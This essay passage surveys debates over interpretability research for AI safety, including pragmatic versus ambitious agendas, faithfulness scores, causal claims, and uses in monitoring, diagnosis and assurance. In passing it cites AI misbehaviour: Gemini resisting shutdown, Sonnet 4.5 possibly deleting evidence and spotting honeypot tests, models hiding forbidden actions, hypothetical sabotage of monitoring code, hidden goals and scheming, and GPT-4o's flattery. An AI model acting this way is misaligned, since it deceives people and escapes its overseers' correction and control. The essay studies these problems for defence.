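Lindsey's team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It works on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of incidents such as cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

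The two companies have therefore moved in a similar direction for different reasons. DeepMind's team was pleasantly surprised by how well black-box methods worked, while Lindsey expects them to get worse. His concern supports developing white-box tools, but not necessarily scoring them on faithfulness. However, if a model's stated reasoning no longer reflects its internal reasoning, researchers also lose an easy way to check their tools' results.

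### Is mechanistic work misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than DeepMind's team in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubt that researchers will ever explain advanced models in terms of neurons and circuits, and they want the field to receive far fewer resources.

One of their arguments is that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If such a short text captured the model's behaviour, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, and these are often where the risks are.

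This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model, but an explanation of one behaviour can ignore most of the model. For example, Arora and colleagues explained Llama's choice between "is" and "are" with a tiny share of its neurons. But their test sentences were too alike to show whether the same neurons handle unusual ones, so the study doesn't answer the point about unusual cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress those patterns. But weather forecasters still calculate how air moves and exchanges heat, so they use mechanisms on a larger scale. The comparison supports a coarser level of explanation, and researchers can test coarse explanations for faithfulness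 too.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) is more optimistic. Potts points out that people built neural networks, which are closed and deterministic systems, so understanding them should be easier than understanding living things. Biologists haven't given up, and he thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious. Being able to inspect and rerun every part of a network is an advantage. However, people designed only the training process, and the solutions that networks learn may still be too complicated to explain.

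The third argument is the field's record. Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the answer, but one method's maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, until researchers tried a different dataset.
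- After months of work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers found components involved in one task, but these did worse when the format of the question changed slightly.

These are serious failures, but researchers discovered them by testing whether the explanations were accurate and general, so they are at least as good a reason to demand stricter faithfulness tests as to give up on mechanistic explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott are also less critical of their preferred alternative, representation engineering. They credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack, but don't compare it with simpler methods. In AXBENCH, ordinary prompting steered models better than any method that changed their activations.

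### Tasks that reward shortcuts

A common objection to putting tasks first is that researchers will overfit to them. DeepMind's team raises this objection itself, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now".

Suppose a benchmark contains 200 lies and the model admits to 190 of them in its reasoning. A detector that relies on these admissions catches 95% of the lies. If a later model admits to only 20 of 200, the same detector catches 10%. Raising its benchmark score from 95% to 100% might do nothing to prevent this drop.

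The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy could mislead them, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy if it stops tracking the North Star. This advice is sensible but can be hard to follow, because researchers use a proxy when they can't yet measure what they care about, so they may not notice when the proxy stops tracking it. In this example, they could test the detector on lies without admissions only if they had already thought of that weakness.

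In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue against a purely pragmatic approach. They say that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal, so researchers still have to ask what their tool has found. They cite Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes failed on shifted data. Joshi and colleagues blame this failure on training data that didn't determine which features would generalise.

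The example only partly supports Joshi and colleagues' position. Ordinary linear probes often did better on the same shifted data, though they also had no guarantee of having found the right features. Joshi and colleagues are right that good performance on one dataset guarantees little about performance on others. But a team choosing between two tools that both lacked that guarantee would have learned more from testing them on shifted data than from asking which had a better theoretical justification.

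Methods can also get high faithfulness scores by taking shortcuts. Flexible alignment maps got perfect scores on random networks, and some circuits outscored others that described the model better. Overfitting is therefore a reason to distrust any single score, including a faithfulness score. Understanding how a tool works can also help predict where it will fail. Someone who knew that the lie detector relied on admissions could predict that it would miss lies the model didn't admit to, without knowing how the model lies.

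In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two aims for interpretability work, understanding models and improving a chosen metric, and worries about researchers pursuing both. Yogesh expects them to end up favouring the metric, because "the metric moved" is easier to recognise as progress. They would then do the extra work of using a model's internals, lose to less demanding methods that don't use them, and drop projects that might have taught them something. Yogesh would rather they commit to one aim or the other.

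Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which can describe thoughts that aren't in the activation and doesn't show which part of the activation led to a description. Yogesh thinks such tools may fail on both faithfulness and downstream tasks. These weaknesses are real, but agents with an autoencoder won Anthropic's auditing game several times as often as agents without one, so the tool has had some success on downstream tasks. It is also fair to count the extra resources a tool needs against it, since a safety team would need them too.

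### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the DeepMind post for a different reason. He argued in a comment that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to say in advance how they will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of theories they had not yet thought of, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

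He thinks many safety researchers have settled for small reductions in risk and no longer try to find a fundamental solution. He later clarified that he was mainly criticising other parts of the field, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

In reply, another commenter said that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such improvements to substantially reduce the risk from AI. A different reader asked whether the curiosity Ngo praises had also led to the AI systems people now worry about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers did want to understand intelligence, but that deep learning researchers put this aim on hold to improve results that were easier to measure.

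DeepMind's team agrees that curiosity-driven research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they think many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. Researchers can still explore, but the team suggests doing so freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the result. Researchers who can't find one may extend the period, but only once.

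Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded. To know whether curiosity is the better strategy, we would also have to count those who spent decades on something that led nowhere. Potts's similar argument about number theory, which seemed useless until modern encryption, has the same weakness. But a rule that ends most projects after a month would also end some whose value takes years to appear, and nobody would find out what they might have discovered.

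Even if Ngo is right, his argument is about which research to support, not which tools to trust. A funder could support ten years of open-ended work on circuits while a safety team refused to use any of the resulting tools until they had performed well on a task.

### Can anyone fully understand a model?

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up. Gao worked on OpenAI's sparse circuits research, though he was giving his own opinion. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt.

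He compares it to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to see what the program is doing. The debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding should be most useful when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model behaves well but might be scheming.

The other benefit, Gao argues, is that a safety team is more likely to notice when a new kind of model is about to break its method if it knows why the method works. By contrast, a programmer who changes settings at random until a program works can't tell when it will break again.

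Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, or use causal scrubbing to test a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. He sees this as room to improve and blames slow progress partly on incentives, since stricter tests make a paper's results less impressive.

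Gao's main evidence is OpenAI's work on training models from scratch to have simpler circuits. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentence has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao reports that the OpenAI approach explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and that people can often understand a whole circuit in a day.

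The new circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just prompts for the same task. For the Mary and John sentence, a circuit would then also have to determine that a name should come next.

The comparison favors the new method because the simpler circuits come from models built to have them. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the approach to existing models, but that would be a further step. He adds that neurons picked at random from the purpose-built models are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits, and that the test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. For now, he hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

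A commenter on the post doubted that the goal makes sense. A model absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't be enough either. To be certain of the answer, a person would have to show that nothing else in the model changes it. Even an informal argument for this is difficult, because some components take over when researchers disable others, and some work against the right answer. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different AI systems in the future.

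Gao's most convincing point is that researchers can make measurable progress without full understanding. But partial understanding may not bring a proportional share of the benefits he describes. A debugger that shows only half of a program can help researchers find a bug, but they can't rule out scheming in a model if they can explain only half of it.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers match their evidence to their claims instead of choosing one criterion for everything. They use a ladder of three kinds of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here it is applied to refusals:

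| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| **Association:** do certain activations go along with refusals? | Someone can predict refusals from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| **Intervention:** does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusals on prompts like these | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
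| **Counterfactual:** would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked in this case | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence for an answer to one question doesn't establish an answer further down the table.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something. They call the study a pilot and attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

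They also suggest that different tasks need different degrees of precision about what a tool has found. A small example shows why. Suppose a model represents a request's harmfulness *h* and politeness *p*, but a tool finds two mixtures of them:

u = h + p and v = h − p

For a request with h = 3 and p = 1, the tool reports u = 4 and v = 2. A linear classifier can recover the harmfulness exactly, because (u + v) / 2 = 3. But if a researcher tries to remove harmfulness by setting u to 0, h only falls to 1, and p falls to −1, which makes the request rude. The tool is good enough for detecting harmfulness but not for changing it without also changing politeness.

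Joshi and colleagues therefore require the least for classification. For steering, they suggest that a tool may mix related concepts, such as violence and weapons, as long as it keeps them apart from unrelated ones. For editing a single piece of knowledge, the tool must separate each concept from all the others. They offer these requirements as a starting point and list the minimum for reliable steering and editing as an open question. The editing requirement may be too strict if the aim is only to change a fact, since edits in the ROME experiments worked in many layers. The requirement makes more sense if the edit must also leave everything else unchanged.

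Joshi and colleagues may be too pessimistic about counterfactuals, which they call largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient two treatments and compare the results. They point out that the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. The greater difficulty is that sometimes nobody knows how to make the change they want to test. To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 would have deleted the evidence if it had believed the scenario was real, Anthropic would have needed a way to change only that belief.

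### Monitoring, diagnosis and assurance

If the evidence should fit the claim, the standard for judging a tool should depend on what people use it for. A safety team might use a tool to monitor a model for known problems, diagnose a failure that has already happened, or become more confident that a model doesn't have a certain flaw.

Monitoring provides the best argument for putting tasks first, at least when people can recognise and label what the monitor should catch. Google's and Anthropic's probes meet that condition, so a faithful account of the model would be helpful but not necessary.

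But Lindsey's team wants to monitor for misaligned thoughts that a model never expresses. Researchers can plant such thoughts in model organisms and test a monitor on those, but they have no reliable labels for thoughts that arise naturally. They therefore need evidence that the monitor reads something the model uses. Whether a task score is enough for monitoring depends largely on whether anyone can check the monitor's mistakes.

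**Diagnosis** requires an explanation that is faithful to the cause, but the cause doesn't have to be a circuit. Conflicting instructions explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and mistranslated training examples probably explained why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into code for monitoring AI. The model might be confused or sabotaging the code, and he doesn't expect people to respond properly unless someone can show what happened and why.

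A tool that suggests a diagnosis doesn't need to be faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got useful leads from autoencoders whose training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. An investigator can score such a tool on how often its leads are right and how much time it saves, while judging each final explanation on whether it is true. Potts wrote in 2025 that he knew of no case where interpretability had clearly helped with a safety problem like the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour and fixed it without any known use of circuits. The wrong-language case comes closer to being such a case, although another model could guess the cause from a description.

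Faithfulness matters most for **assurance**, where current tools have the least to offer. The more likely an audit is to find an existing flaw, the more reassuring it is when it finds nothing. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 60% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If it finds only 15%, the chance is still almost 9%. The team has to estimate the detection rate using goals planted in models, which may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself.

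A complete and faithful account of the model could do better, because it could rule out a hidden goal. Nanda describes this as a narrow way for interpretability to help, and his team considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. A partial account with a high faithfulness score is not a substitute, because a circuit can reproduce nearly all of a model's ordinary behaviour while leaving out a part that becomes active once in a million conversations.

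Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large, varied teams of people and AI systems to attack the model and expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise and conditions become more adversarial. This problem has already appeared in part, since Sonnet 4.5 recognised most of Anthropic's honeypots as tests.
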